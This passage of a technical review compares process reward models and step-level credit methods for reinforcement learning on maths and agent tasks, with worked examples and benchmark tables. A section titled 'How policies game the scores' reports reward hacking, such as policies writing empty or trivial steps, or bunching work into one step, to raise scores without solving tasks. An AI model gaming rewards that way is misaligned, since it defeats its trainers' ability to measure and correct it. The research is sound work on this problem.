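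The two tests were ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions. In best-of-8 selection, a Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the process reward model chose the one with the highest product of step scores. The table gives averages over four problem sets for ProcessBench and seven benchmarks for best-of-8.

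| Labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

Only the judge labels and Qwen's Monte Carlo labels give a controlled comparison, because they covered the same solutions. The human labels covered different solutions, those in PRM800K, which could explain some of their lead. Even so, the model trained on human labels had less than a third as much data, all of it from MATH, and it also did best on the two harder problem sets.

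Best-of-8 selection reverses the order of the first three rows, but their scores are only one point apart. All four models also did worse than a majority vote over the eight answers, which scored 66.2 without any reward model. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that Monte Carlo labels are better for selection, and much stronger evidence that best-of-8 accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model can find errors.

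### Why continuations mislabel steps

Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer recovers from it 20 percent of the time. The probability that at least one of eight endings succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83

so the wrong step usually gets the label "correct". The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If the completer succeeds only 10 percent of the time after a correct step, all eight endings fail with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, and the correct step gets the label "wrong".

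Both mistakes make the rule less likely to find the first error. For example, a solution might have five correct steps, each followed by success 30 percent of the time, and then a wrong step followed by success 20 percent of the time. The chance that all five correct steps pass is 74 percent, and the chance that the wrong step fails is 17 percent. The rule finds the first error only if both happen, which is 12 percent of the time.

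Requiring two successful endings instead of one wouldn't solve this. It would lower the wrong step's chance of passing from 83 to 50 percent, but it would also lower each correct step's chance from 94 to 74 percent. Zhang and colleagues tried stricter thresholds, and the results got steadily worse on both tests.

Their detailed results fit this account. On grade-school problems, where a completer seldom fails after a correct step, training on Monte Carlo labels gave a higher F1 than training on judge labels (74.0 against 60.9). On OlympiadBench, it gave a lower F1 (19.4 against 39.4). The model trained on Monte Carlo labels classified only 41.3 percent of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions as correct, compared with 97.1 percent for the model trained on judge labels. The Monte Carlo labels seem to have led the model to classify difficult steps as wrong.

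### Why best-of-8 favours Monte Carlo labels

Best-of-8 selection counts a solution as a success if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. A process reward model that correctly rejects such a solution can score lower for doing so. Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer, so they suit this test better than they suit finding errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly on the ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but end correctly. The model trained on PRM800K found the error in 38.2 percent of them, averaged over the four problem sets, compared with 3.8 percent for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data. Four of the published process reward models they examined gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. Since the lowest score has the most influence on a product or minimum, these models' scores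 for whole solutions often depended more on the answer than on the reasoning.

The right way to combine step scores also depends on the labels. In the egg problem, the values after the five steps are 0.60, 0.80, 0.50, 0.95 and 1.00. Their product is 0.23, even though the solution reached the right answer. Each value already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same difficulty several times. The last value is the better choice, and Zhang and colleagues found that it worked best for models trained on Monte Carlo labels. For human and judge labels, the product and the minimum worked better. The table's best-of-8 results all use the product, so the method of combining scores can't explain why Monte Carlo labels did better there.

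### Keeping only the labels that agree

A judge can accept a plausible but invalid argument, while a continuation can repair an error or fail after a correct step. Because these mistakes have different causes, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step, which they call consensus filtering. About 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions remained. Training on these gave a much better ProcessBench score than training on the full set with Monte Carlo labels, and about the same score as training on the full set with judge labels.

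Before filtering, training on yes-or-no labels worked about as well as training on the share of successful endings. After filtering, yes-or-no labels did substantially better. A share of 0.3 after a valid step reflects the completer's limits, and training on it teaches the model to give correct steps low scores.

The team's final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger filtered set of about 1.5 million samples, reached an F1 of 73.5. The 72-billion-parameter judge that helped to label its data reached only 61.2, so copying the judge doesn't fully explain the result. The final model also scored 67.6 in best-of-8 selection, ahead of the majority vote.

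### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

In October 2024, three months before the Qwen study, *Rewarding Progress* argued for nearly the opposite design, in which a process reward measures how much a step changes the chance of success, even if the step isn't mathematically correct or relevant. A model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds a solution, so rewarding correctness could discourage useful exploration.

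The paper also argues against using the value itself as the reward. Suppose a search can keep only one of two partial solutions. The last step lowered the value of the first from 0.60 to 0.55 and raised the value of the second from 0.30 to 0.50. Selecting by value keeps the first, even though its last step made it worse. The change in value, −0.05 against +0.20, shows which step helped. The paper uses a weighted combination of the value and its change, so the score reflects both how promising a partial solution is and whether its last step made progress.

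The change in value must come from a separate prover policy μ, for a reason that follows from the policy gradient. Training on the outcome reward already weights each step, on average, by its advantage under the current policy π. Adding a progress reward with weight α changes the weighting to

A^π + α A^μ

If μ and π are the same, this equals (1 + α) A^π. The update is larger but points in the same direction, so the extra reward adds no new information on average. This argument for a separate prover concerns only the direction of the average update. VinePPO still benefits from estimating the policy's own advantages because its estimates are less noisy.

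A useful prover has to distinguish between the steps that the policy might write, and its ranking must not conflict too strongly with the policy's own advantages. One way to get such a prover is to let the policy try K times and keep the best answer. If the policy's chance of success is Q, the prover's chance with a perfect answer checker is 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. The effect on a step's reward depends on how hard the problem is:

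| Policy's chance before and after the step | Progress, policy itself | Progress, best of 4 | Progress, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

On the hard problem, giving the prover four attempts nearly triples the measured progress. On the easier problem, the prover usually succeeds anyway, so a good step receives little credit. Best-of-4 performed best in the paper's search experiments, ahead of best-of-2 and best-of-32.

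The experiments tested verifiers trained to predict progress, using Gemma models on MATH problems. Search guided by these verifiers was more than 8 percent more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions. The abstract reports 1.5 to 5 times better compute efficiency, while the results section gives 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest. In reinforcement learning, adding the progress reward raised test accuracy by more than 7 percent over outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as many samples.

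In the reinforcement learning runs, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover, even for a 9-billion-parameter policy. This is good evidence that the prover does more than provide a stronger model to imitate. The policy also outperformed its prover within a few updates and continued to benefit from the reward.

Correctness and progress scores differ most clearly on valid restatements and on errors that the prover easily repairs, as in the egg problem. A correctness score is better for checking whether a solution is sound, while a progress score is better for finding steps that help a policy reach correct answers. A progress score does not penalize bad reasoning that still leads to correct answers.

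### Judges that write before scoring

Most process reward models output a number without explaining it. Xiong and colleagues instead used GRPO to train a judge that writes an analysis of the step and then gives a verdict. The judge received a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched a label based on 16 continuations.

They tried three rules for producing those labels. The any-success rule accepts a step if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, so it gives the same label to a step that raises the chance of success from 10 to 50 percent and to one that lowers it from 60 to 55. The ratio rule accepts a step only if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, is above a threshold. The effective-reward rule takes the success rate and adds the step's progress under a best-of-n prover, as in *Rewarding Progress*.

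The any-success rule almost always misses the error in step 3 of the egg solution because the value after the step is still 0.50. But the value before the step was 0.80, so the ratio of the value after to the value before is 0.63. This is below the threshold of 0.8 that Xiong and colleagues used in one experiment, so the step would be labeled "wrong" if the values were exact.

These are the ProcessBench scores for their 7-billion-parameter models:

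| Model | Any-success labels | Ratio labels | Effective-reward labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without reasoning | 38.9 | 35.7 | 39.7 |
| StepWiser judge | 53.8 | 60.5 | 61.9 |

The judge did far better than the classifier with every kind of label. Both the written analysis and the reinforcement learning helped. A version trained by reinforcement learning to give a verdict without analysis scored 47.9 on the ratio labels, about halfway between the classifier and the full judge. Balancing the data also mattered, because many more steps were labeled "correct" than "wrong". Without balancing, the judge accepted too many steps, and its score also fell to 47.9.

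On ProcessBench, which measures correctness, the judge scored 7 to 8 points higher with the labels that took progress into account than with any-success labels, though the choice made no consistent difference for a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. The judge's result qualifies the disagreement between the two views. A sharp fall in the chance of success often comes from an error, even if the model can recover from it, so progress can help identify wrong steps although it doesn't define correctness.

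The ratio labels still contain a lot of noise. If a harmless step leaves the success rate at 0.5, the ratio estimated from two independent sets of 16 continuations will be 0.8 or lower about 28 percent of the time. The judge's scores are evidently more reliable than the individual labels it was trained on, probably because random errors partly average out over a large training set.

Xiong and colleagues also used the judge to check steps as a model wrote them. Whenever the judge rejected a step, the model tried again, up to five times. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 73.3 to 79.0 percent, compared with 76.7 percent for a classifier trained on the same ratio labels.

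### Cleaning up Monte Carlo labels

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve Monte Carlo labels without a large judge. It compares Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in ProcessBench and finds both of the mistakes described above. Labels that put the first error too early came mainly from problems the completer could seldom solve. For the stronger Qwen completers, labels that put the first error too late were more common on problems the completer usually solved, because the completer could repair the error and continue.

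Their remedy begins with choosing problems that the completer solves fairly often. They accept its correct solutions to these problems without checking each step, and sample continuations only for the incorrect ones. For the two steps before the apparent first error, they replace the yes-or-no label with a graded one:

label = min( success rate after the step / success rate on the whole problem, 1 )

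The division reduces the effect of the completer's ability. If the completer solves a problem 40 percent of the time and still succeeds 40 percent of the time after a step, that step gets a label of 1 instead of 0.4. The graded labels also allow for the possibility that the actual error came slightly earlier than the continuations suggested.

Trained on 197,000 samples, the resulting model had an average F1 of 59.1, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on PRM800K's human labels. Its lead comes from the easier problems. It scored 80.9 against 68.2 on GSM8K, but 45.9 against 50.7 on OlympiadBench, and the two models were almost equal on Omni-MATH. The paper's headline improvement from 19.9 to 59.1 is also less informative than it looks, because 19.9 is the score of a language model not trained as a process reward model.

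Sun and colleagues use a similar ratio to label steps, and reject a step if the success rate after it is at most half the original rate. Their rule would still accept step 3 of the egg solution, since 0.50 divided by the starting value of 0.60 is 0.83. To make the estimate more precise, they also weight each continuation by the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely its text is. As published, the formula gives more weight to less likely continuations, which is hard to reconcile with their aim to estimate the probability of success.

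### Taking the reward from the policy itself

SPRO dispenses with both the labels and the separate reward model. Its paper, *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, derives a reward for each token from how much training has changed that token's probability. The cumulative reward up to token t is

Rₜ = β Σⱼ log [ π(aⱼ | sⱼ) / π_ref(aⱼ | sⱼ) ], summed from the first token to token t

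where π_ref is the policy before training and β sets the scale. A token whose probability has doubled adds β log 2 to the total. SPRO then subtracts the average total at the same token position over all the sampled solutions to the problem, including the one it is scoring but leaving out any that have already ended. The result is the "masked step advantage", which removes no steps from the text, and SPRO adds it to the GRPO advantage. If only one solution is still running at that position, its total equals the average and its masked step advantage is zero.

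SPRO's justification is a proof that any language model's outputs are optimal for some reward function, but that function may differ from the reward that training is supposed to maximise. If training has accidentally made a false start more likely, the log-ratio for that false start is positive, and SPRO may reinforce it further. Only the ordinary outcome reward in the GRPO term can correct this. Comparing tokens by position is also rough, because the fortieth token may be part of the setup in one solution and part of a calculation in another.

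Models trained with SPRO nevertheless averaged 36.6 percent accuracy over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 32.3 percent for GRPO, and their solutions were about a third shorter. The paper reports a gain of 12.9 percent, which appears to be relative, since the averages differ by 4.3 points. Versions without the cumulative total or the comparison by position eventually collapsed to about 11 percent accuracy. These results support SPRO as a training method, but they don't show that its scores identify which steps were correct or useful.

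### Asking a decision model about an agent's steps

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, score steps with Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that they didn't train. It answers yes-or-no questions with a probability and writes no text. For each step an agent takes, they ask the model whether the step made progress towards completing the task, given everything before it. The answer is a judgment, so it can differ from progress measured by continuations.

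They standardise the answers over all attempts at the same task and add them to the usual advantage:

advantage = GRPO advantage + w × (p − mean) / max(standard deviation, 0.1)

Here p is the probability that the step made progress, and w is the weight given to the step scores. Unlike GRPO, this method can distinguish useful steps when every attempt at a task fails. Every attempt failed in nine of the 16 task groups in the first training iteration on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

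With the step scores, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy completed 90.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 66.3 percent for GRPO alone. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the success rate rose from 59.1 to 72.2 percent.

To check whether any plausible step score would help, Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a simple rule. The rule gave 0 to a step that was invalid, had no effect, or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 to everything else. After 60 training iterations, the success rates on ALFWorld were as follows:

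| Step score added to GRPO | Rooms seen in training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Simple rule | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Decision model | 72.1% | 82.9% |

The rule did worse than giving no step credit. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. The decision model scored such actions near zero, and the agent almost stopped taking them. Each row comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

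Even the decision model's scores created a bad incentive on WebShop when Fan and colleagues compared each step with all the others. An untrained agent often buys the wrong product, so purchases scored low on average and searches scored high. The agent then learned to browse more and buy less. Comparing purchases only with purchases, and searches only with searches, removed that incentive.

The decision model also sees whether the attempt succeeded before it scores the steps. Fan and colleagues found that the type of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, which suggests that the model wasn't just repeating the outcome. But they don't know what data the decision model learned from, and they tested only one small policy on two benchmarks, so the paper's title claims more than their evidence supports.

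### How policies game the scores

The rule's failure on ALFWorld is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* describes process reward models as more vulnerable to this than outcome rewards based on a known answer. A process reward model produces many scores that a policy can exploit, and during training the policy soon writes solutions unlike those in the reward model's training data.

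Reward hacking was reportedly one reason the Chinese AI company DeepSeek did not use process reward models for its R1 reasoning model. Cheng and colleagues cite DeepSeek's 2025 paper on the danger of reward hacking and report that it lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The SPRO paper also cites DeepSeek's paper, but for the problem that automatic labels often don't provide reliable supervision. The Qwen team's results on Monte Carlo labels support this.

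Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the hacking to the way reinforcement learning adds up rewards. Normally, a step's return is the sum of its own score and all later ones. They replace the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and the steps after it get zero. Their method is called PURE. Suppose a process reward model that can give negative scores evaluates the egg solution:

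| Step | Score | Return by summation | Return by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restatement | +0.9 | +2.8 | −0.7 |
| 2. 6 × 4 = 24 | +0.8 | +1.9 | −0.7 |
| 3. 24 × 3 = 62 | −0.7 | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| 4. Check, giving 72 | +0.9 | +1.8 | 0 |
| 5. The total is 72 | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |

With summation, the error has a higher return than the correct final line because the good steps after it outweigh its own score. Another restatement with a score of +0.9 would add 0.9 to the first step's return. With the minimum, the extra restatement would not raise that return.

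In practice, Cheng and colleagues get this effect by rescaling the scores before the usual summation:

rₖ* = rₖ × exp(−rₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

The lowest score gets the most weight, and as the temperature T approaches zero, so do the weights on the other scores. The rest of the training code can stay the same.

In one training example, summation rewarded the opening "thinking" steps and penalised the incorrect solution steps that followed. The policy learned to increase its reward by writing the thinking steps and never solving the problem. According to the training record *Logs of PURE*, the run with summation had collapsed by training step 80, with an average benchmark score of about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With the minimum, training on process rewards alone reached 49.3, close to the 48.3 from rewards for correct answers. Adding correct-answer rewards for a tenth of the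 data gave the best result, 53.3.

Using the minimum penalizes a model for an error even if the model later corrects it. The egg solution ends with the right answer, yet its first three steps get a negative return and the step that repairs the error gets zero. Rewards for correct answers can offset this, which may be one reason the combination did better.

Taking the minimum also creates an incentive to write fewer steps. If a process reward model wrongly gives a low score to 5 percent of good steps, independently of one another, a ten-step solution has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one low score, compared with 5 percent for a one-step solution. Cheng and colleagues observed policies that reduced their solutions to one step, or to none, and changed how the method calculates its baseline to discourage this. The policy in the ScalePRM experiment instead split its work into many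 small steps, because its reward favoured them.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar behaviour with process reward models trained with and without human labels. Policies learned to produce empty or nonsensical answers that received high scores, although this took much longer with the model trained without labels. In a later run with a different reward model, these answers disappeared, but the policy began to put its entire solution into one long step. The process reward model then gave the whole solution a single score, so every part received the same credit again.

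## Turning step scores into training updates

Most training methods that use removal scores turn them into positive weights and multiply the solution's advantage by them. A positive weight can change the size of an update but not its direction, so a harmful step in a correct solution still becomes more likely. A value-based advantage can be negative for the same step, in which case the update makes the step less likely.

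### One update to a wrong step

Step 3 of the egg solution, "24 × 3 = 62", is wrong, but the solution still ends with the correct answer, 72. Suppose the policy writes 62 at this point with probability 0.20 and 72 with probability 0.80. GRPO samples ten solutions, six of them correct, so each correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49 = +0.82.

When there are only two options, one gradient step of size η changes the gap between their logits by

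2η(1 − p) × credit

where p is the probability of the option that the model wrote. With η = 0.1, a single update has these effects:

| Credit rule | Credit for step 3 | Probability of 62 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +0.82 | 0.222 |
| Removal weight of 0.5 | +0.41 | 0.211 |
| Removal weight of 4.0 | +3.27 | 0.297 |
| Value-based advantage | −0.30 | 0.192 |

Khandoga and colleagues use weights from 0.5 to 4.0. Step 3 would probably get a low weight, since deleting a wrong total shouldn't make 72 less likely. But even a weight of 0.5 only slows the growth of the error.

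Failed solutions have the opposite problem. If the model had stopped at 62, its answer would have depended on the correct step "6 × 4 = 24" as well as the error. Both steps would have high removal scores, so the correct one could get four times the penalty it gets under uniform credit.

Over many solutions, however, uniform credit moves probability from 62 to 72. Before division by the standard deviation, solutions containing the error get +0.4 or −0.6. They succeed half the time, so their average credit is −0.10. For the value before the step to be 0.80, solutions that write 72 there must succeed 87.5 percent of the time, so their average credit is +0.275.

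Removal weights can speed this up. If the error has a weight of 0.5 when the solution recovers and 4.0 when it fails, its average credit falls from −0.10 to −1.10. This is the most favourable case for removal weights, and it seems plausible for arithmetic slips.

They can also push the policy the wrong way. For example, a risky detour might lower the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.50. The answer depends on the detour when it works, but when it fails, the model abandons it and guesses. If the detour's weight is 4.0 in the successes and 0.5 in the failures, its average credit is +0.65. Training then makes the detour more likely even though it does harm, and collecting more samples doesn't correct this.

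### Weights that depend on the outcome

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, reduce the problem in failed solutions by letting the weight depend on the sign of the solution's advantage. Their method, RECAP, gives each step the score

score = responsibility × exp( α × sign(A) × Δ )

where A is the solution's advantage and Δ is the change in the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens when the step joins the text before it. α controls how much Δ matters. In a failed solution, a step with Δ = +0.5 has its penalty multiplied by e^−0.5, or 0.61, if α is 1. A step with Δ = −0.7 has its penalty multiplied by 2.01. In a correct solution the factors are reversed, so helpful steps get more credit.

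The responsibility term deals with repetition. A language model labels whether each step needs an earlier step, uses it as context or only restates it. The method then passes credit backwards from the final answer along these links, but passes none through restatements. In the egg solution, step 5 repeats the 72 from step 4, so step 4 gets credit only if the labelling model also links it directly to the answer.

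RECAP then rescales the scores so that they average 1 over the tokens, and mixes them with uniform credit. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.7 points over GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks and shortened the reasoning by 8 to 31 percent. But its weights can't be negative, so a misleading step in a correct solution gets a smaller reward rather than a penalty.

Giving a step zero weight is a compromise between reinforcing and discouraging it. *SWE-MeM* (2026), which trains coding agents, excludes invalid tool calls and repetitive steps in successful attempts from the update in this way. This suits cases where a rule can identify a bad step but nobody knows how much harm it did.

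### Rescaling the scores

Khandoga and colleagues convert removal scores into weights in two steps. Within each solution, they rescale the scores I to run from 0 to 1, then map the result to the range from 0.5 to 4.0:

Î = (I − lowest I) / (highest I − lowest I)

w = 0.5 + 3.5 × Î

Tokens outside the detected spans get a weight of 1, and tokens in the final answer get 1.5. (The paper later counts answer tokens among those with the maximum weight of 4.0, so checking the code would help anyone reproducing the method.) The loss is DAPO's, with each token's term multiplied by its weight w.

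The rescaling uses only the scores within one solution, so it discards their absolute size. Three spans with removal scores of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.013 get weights of 0.5, 2.8 and 4.0, the same as spans with scores of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3, even though the differences between the first three scores are too small to mean anything. A solution with only one detected span has no range to rescale. The small constant that prevents division by zero then makes Î zero, so the span gets a weight of 0.5, half that of text outside the detected spans. A simple safeguard is to keep all the weights at 1 unless the largest score exceeds a fixed minimum.

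The weights also change the size of the update, because nothing makes them average 1. Khandoga and colleagues report that tokens with Î above 0.8 made up 26.3 percent of all tokens and received 42.5 percent of the total weight. Those tokens have weights between 3.3 and 4.0, so the average over all tokens must have been between 2.0 and 2.5. The weighted runs therefore took updates at least twice as large as the baseline's at the same learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam cancel most of a constant change in scale, but not one that varies from solution to solution.

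OAR, the token-scoring method of Li and colleagues, keeps the total fixed. It starts from scores that it has also rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and applies a threshold τ:

- Below the threshold, the raw weight is Î / τ, which is less than 1.
- At or above it, the raw weight is 1 + β(Î − τ) / (1 − τ), which is at least 1.

It then scales the raw weights so that they sum to the number of tokens, as they would under uniform credit. In the main experiments, τ was 0.4 and β was 2. With these values, five tokens with rescaled scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 have raw weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, which sum to 6.5. Multiplying each raw weight by 5/6.5 gives final weights of 0, 0.38, 0.77, 1.54 and 2.31.

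Scaling the weights to the same sum in every solution prevents long solutions, or those with many high scores, from getting a larger total weight. But it doesn't reduce noise in the scores or keep the size of the gradient exactly constant. A token that the policy was almost certain to write contributes very little gradient, so moving weight from such tokens to uncertain ones makes the update larger even if the sum of the weights stays the same.

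### Small gains on grade-school problems

Khandoga and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K for 500 steps, with eight solutions per problem and three random seeds per method. They compared removal weights with ordinary DAPO and two controls. One control drew a random weight between 0.5 and 4.0 for each token. The other inverted the scores, so that the least important spans got the highest weights. These were the test accuracies at the last step:

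| Model | Removal weights | Uniform credit | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The gains over uniform credit are between 0.8 and 1.1 points, or 10 to 14 of the 1,319 test problems. Only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant (p = 0.002), while the other two have p-values of 0.112 and 0.125.

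The paper also compares accuracy over the whole training run, where the p-values for both Qwen models' gains are just below 0.05. Two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about Llama's gain. One lists accuracies of 77.3 and 76.6, a difference of 0.7 points, but the significance table lists a gain of 0.46, the same figure as in the row above it, with a p-value of 0.613. With six tests, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would leave only the result with a p-value of 0.002 significant.

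The controls are more persuasive than the p-values. Random weights average 2.25, so they enlarge the update about as much as the removal weights do, but they gave no consistent gain over uniform credit. A larger update alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. Inverted weights gave the lowest accuracy for all three models, although for Qwen2.5-3B it was only 0.3 points below the accuracy with uniform credit.

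One weakness of the random control is that it draws a new weight for every token, so the weights within a span of 20 or 30 tokens mostly average out and whole steps get nearly equal credit. Shuffling the span weights within each solution would be a stricter test, because it would keep the uneven weighting and change only which span gets which weight.

On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, removal weights gave no lasting benefit. They were 1.1 points ahead of uniform credit after 25 training steps but 2.9 points behind after 250. The best checkpoint scored 54.2 percent with uniform credit and 53.7 percent with removal weights. Khandoga and colleagues suggest this is because a program doesn't converge on a single short answer, since its loops, variables and return statements all have to be right together. However, their span detector looks for arithmetic, so it's unclear from this experiment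 whether the removal scores failed or the detector didn't find the right spans.

### OAR and its threshold

Li and colleagues report larger gains on harder problems. Their averages cover five mathematics benchmarks and include both single-attempt and best-of-32 scores for three of them. OAR-P, which masks one token at a time, averaged 53.7 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 51.3 for GRPO. With the mathematics version of the model, it averaged 59.5, compared with 57.3 for GRPO. OAR-G, the gradient version, needs less compute and averaged 53.2 and 59.2 with the two models, respectively.

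Part of this gain doesn't require measuring a token's effect on the answer. Weighting tokens by the policy's uncertainty (entropy) raised the Qwen2.5-7B average to 52.5, half of OAR-P's gain, but gave only about a quarter of the gain for the mathematics model. Random weights between 0 and 1 gave scores slightly below GRPO's for both models. The results have no error bars, and training limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models use.

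The threshold matters more than the choice between OAR-P and OAR-G. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-7B with OAR-G:

| Setting | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, uniform credit | 90.5 | 75.8 |
| τ = 0.3 | 91.2 | 78.1 |
| τ = 0.4 | 91.4 | 78.7 |
| τ = 0.7 | 89.8 | 74.2 |
| τ = 1.0, suppression only | 85.2 | 70.1 |
| τ = 0, boosting only | 81.5 | 61.3 |

On MATH-500, the best setting gained 2.9 points over uniform credit and the worst lost 14.5. The paper marks the worst run, which used τ = 0, as unstable or collapsed. This result is the hardest to explain, because with τ = 0 the raw weights run only from 1 to 3 and no token gets zero, so the setting should be fairly close to uniform credit. Repeating the run with other seeds would show whether boosting is that harmful or the run was unlucky.

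### Less credit for sensitive tokens

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, got better results by giving sensitive tokens less credit. Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), leaves the solution intact, adds a prompt about its correctness, and measures how the probability of each token in the solution changes. OAR defines sensitivity differently, so the two methods only appear to be opposites.

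It does this twice. One prompt states that the solution is correct and praises it lavishly, and the other states that it is wrong and condemns it just as strongly. A token's sensitivity s is the larger of the two changes in its log-probability, ignoring the sign. Tokens with s below 0.05 keep a weight of 1. The others get

w = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − exp[ −10(s − 0.05) ])

which approaches 0.8 for very sensitive tokens. The method then rescales the weights to average 1 within the solution.

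The most sensitive tokens were mostly words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and equals signs were barely sensitive. Reducing the credit of these words moves credit towards calculations, as Khandoga and colleagues' weights also do, so the two results don't contradict each other. Both fit poorly with *Thought Anchors*, where planning and backtracking sentences mattered more than calculations, though a word like "Wait" is only part of a backtracking sentence.

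Averaged over five competition benchmarks, CSCR scored 53.7 percent with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 49.0 for GRPO. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 73.3, compared with 71.2. (The gains printed beside the scores in the paper's main table are larger because they compare CSCR with the untrained model.)

These gains are surprisingly large for such a small intervention. Only 15 to 18 percent of tokens passed the threshold under either prompt, and none lost more than a fifth of its weight before the final rescaling. Increasing the weights of sensitive tokens by up to a fifth also improved on GRPO, though by less. Since mild changes in either direction helped, part of the gain may come from something other than correct credit. Stronger reductions, of up to 50 or 100 percent, made training collapse.

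He and colleagues also tested what happens when a token's score determines the sign of its credit. They gave the policy the correct answer and measured whether each token became more or less likely. For the tokens whose probability changed most, they replaced the sign of the GRPO advantage with the direction of that change. This reversed the credit of only 1.5 to 5 percent of tokens, but every run collapsed within about 30 updates, and the models ended up repeating words such as "the" and "but".

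The scores did not reliably show whether credit should be positive or negative. When He and colleagues compared the praising and condemning prompts, more than 90 percent of the tokens that reacted clearly to both moved in the same direction. Using a positive weight is therefore a sensible precaution when a score may have the wrong sign. A value-based method can justify negative credit for a single step because it observes whether solutions succeed after that step. However, it also gets many signs wrong when it samples few continuations.

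Researchers disagree on whether a large effect on the answer deserves a reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, perturb a step's internal representation and give a higher reward if the answer distribution stays the same. They regard stability as a sign of sound reasoning and sensitivity as a sign of a lucky shortcut. OAR, by contrast, would give the most credit to tokens with a large effect. Perturbing an empty phrase would also leave the answer unchanged, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues add a second term favouring representations that stay strong under the perturbation.

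### Restarting from the first error

Instead of distributing credit over a finished solution, training can return to the step that went wrong and try again. Samanta and colleagues do this with a method called Self-Reset Policy Optimization:

1. Sample solutions to a problem until one fails.
2. Show the policy its failed solution as a numbered list of thoughts, and ask for the number of the first wrong one.
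3. Keep everything before that thought, and sample four continuations.
4. Compute GRPO advantages within this group of four, and train only on the new text.

The rest of the batch is four ordinary solutions generated from the start of the problem. Suppose the model resets the egg solution to just before step 3, and three of the four continuations succeed. Each successful continuation gets an advantage of +0.58, and the failed one gets −1.73. The update excludes the two correct opening steps, so they get no penalty.

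The mean reward of continuations sampled from the same reset point estimates the value at that point, so comparing each continuation's reward with the mean gives a value-based advantage. In ordinary GRPO, the group mean estimates the value only at the start of the problem. Within each continuation, every token still gets the same credit.

Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad problems. Every method used about eight sampled solutions or continuations per problem and was run with three seeds. Resetting to the self-identified error gave the best result on seven of ten benchmarks for Qwen and six of ten for OLMo. Resetting to a random thought did about as well as GRPO. Because the two reset methods differ only in where they restart, the difference in their results is good evidence that the location matters.

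On the olympiad problems, the only kind used in training, the Qwen model scored 26.0 percent before training, 25.0 with GRPO and 25.5 with self-chosen resets. The large gains were instead on science and commonsense questions, where results also varied widely between seeds. On physics questions, the model scored 45.5 percent with self-chosen resets and 26.9 with GRPO, with standard deviations of 11.8 and 6.8 points. It isn't clear that dividing credit better in mathematical solutions would produce this pattern.

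The model was often wrong about where its own errors were. Samanta and colleagues compared its choices of where to reset on programming problems with those of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the model's resets came after the first error, so the retained text already contained a mistake. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 16.3 percent of those cases, compared with 28.7 percent when the retained text was sound.

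### Writing the correct step

Restarting helps only if the policy can sometimes find a better step by itself. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed 128 times in a row. Continuing from the first wrong step succeeded in 0.071 percent of attempts and restarting just before it in 0.073 percent, so on these problems finding the error barely helped without knowing what to write instead.

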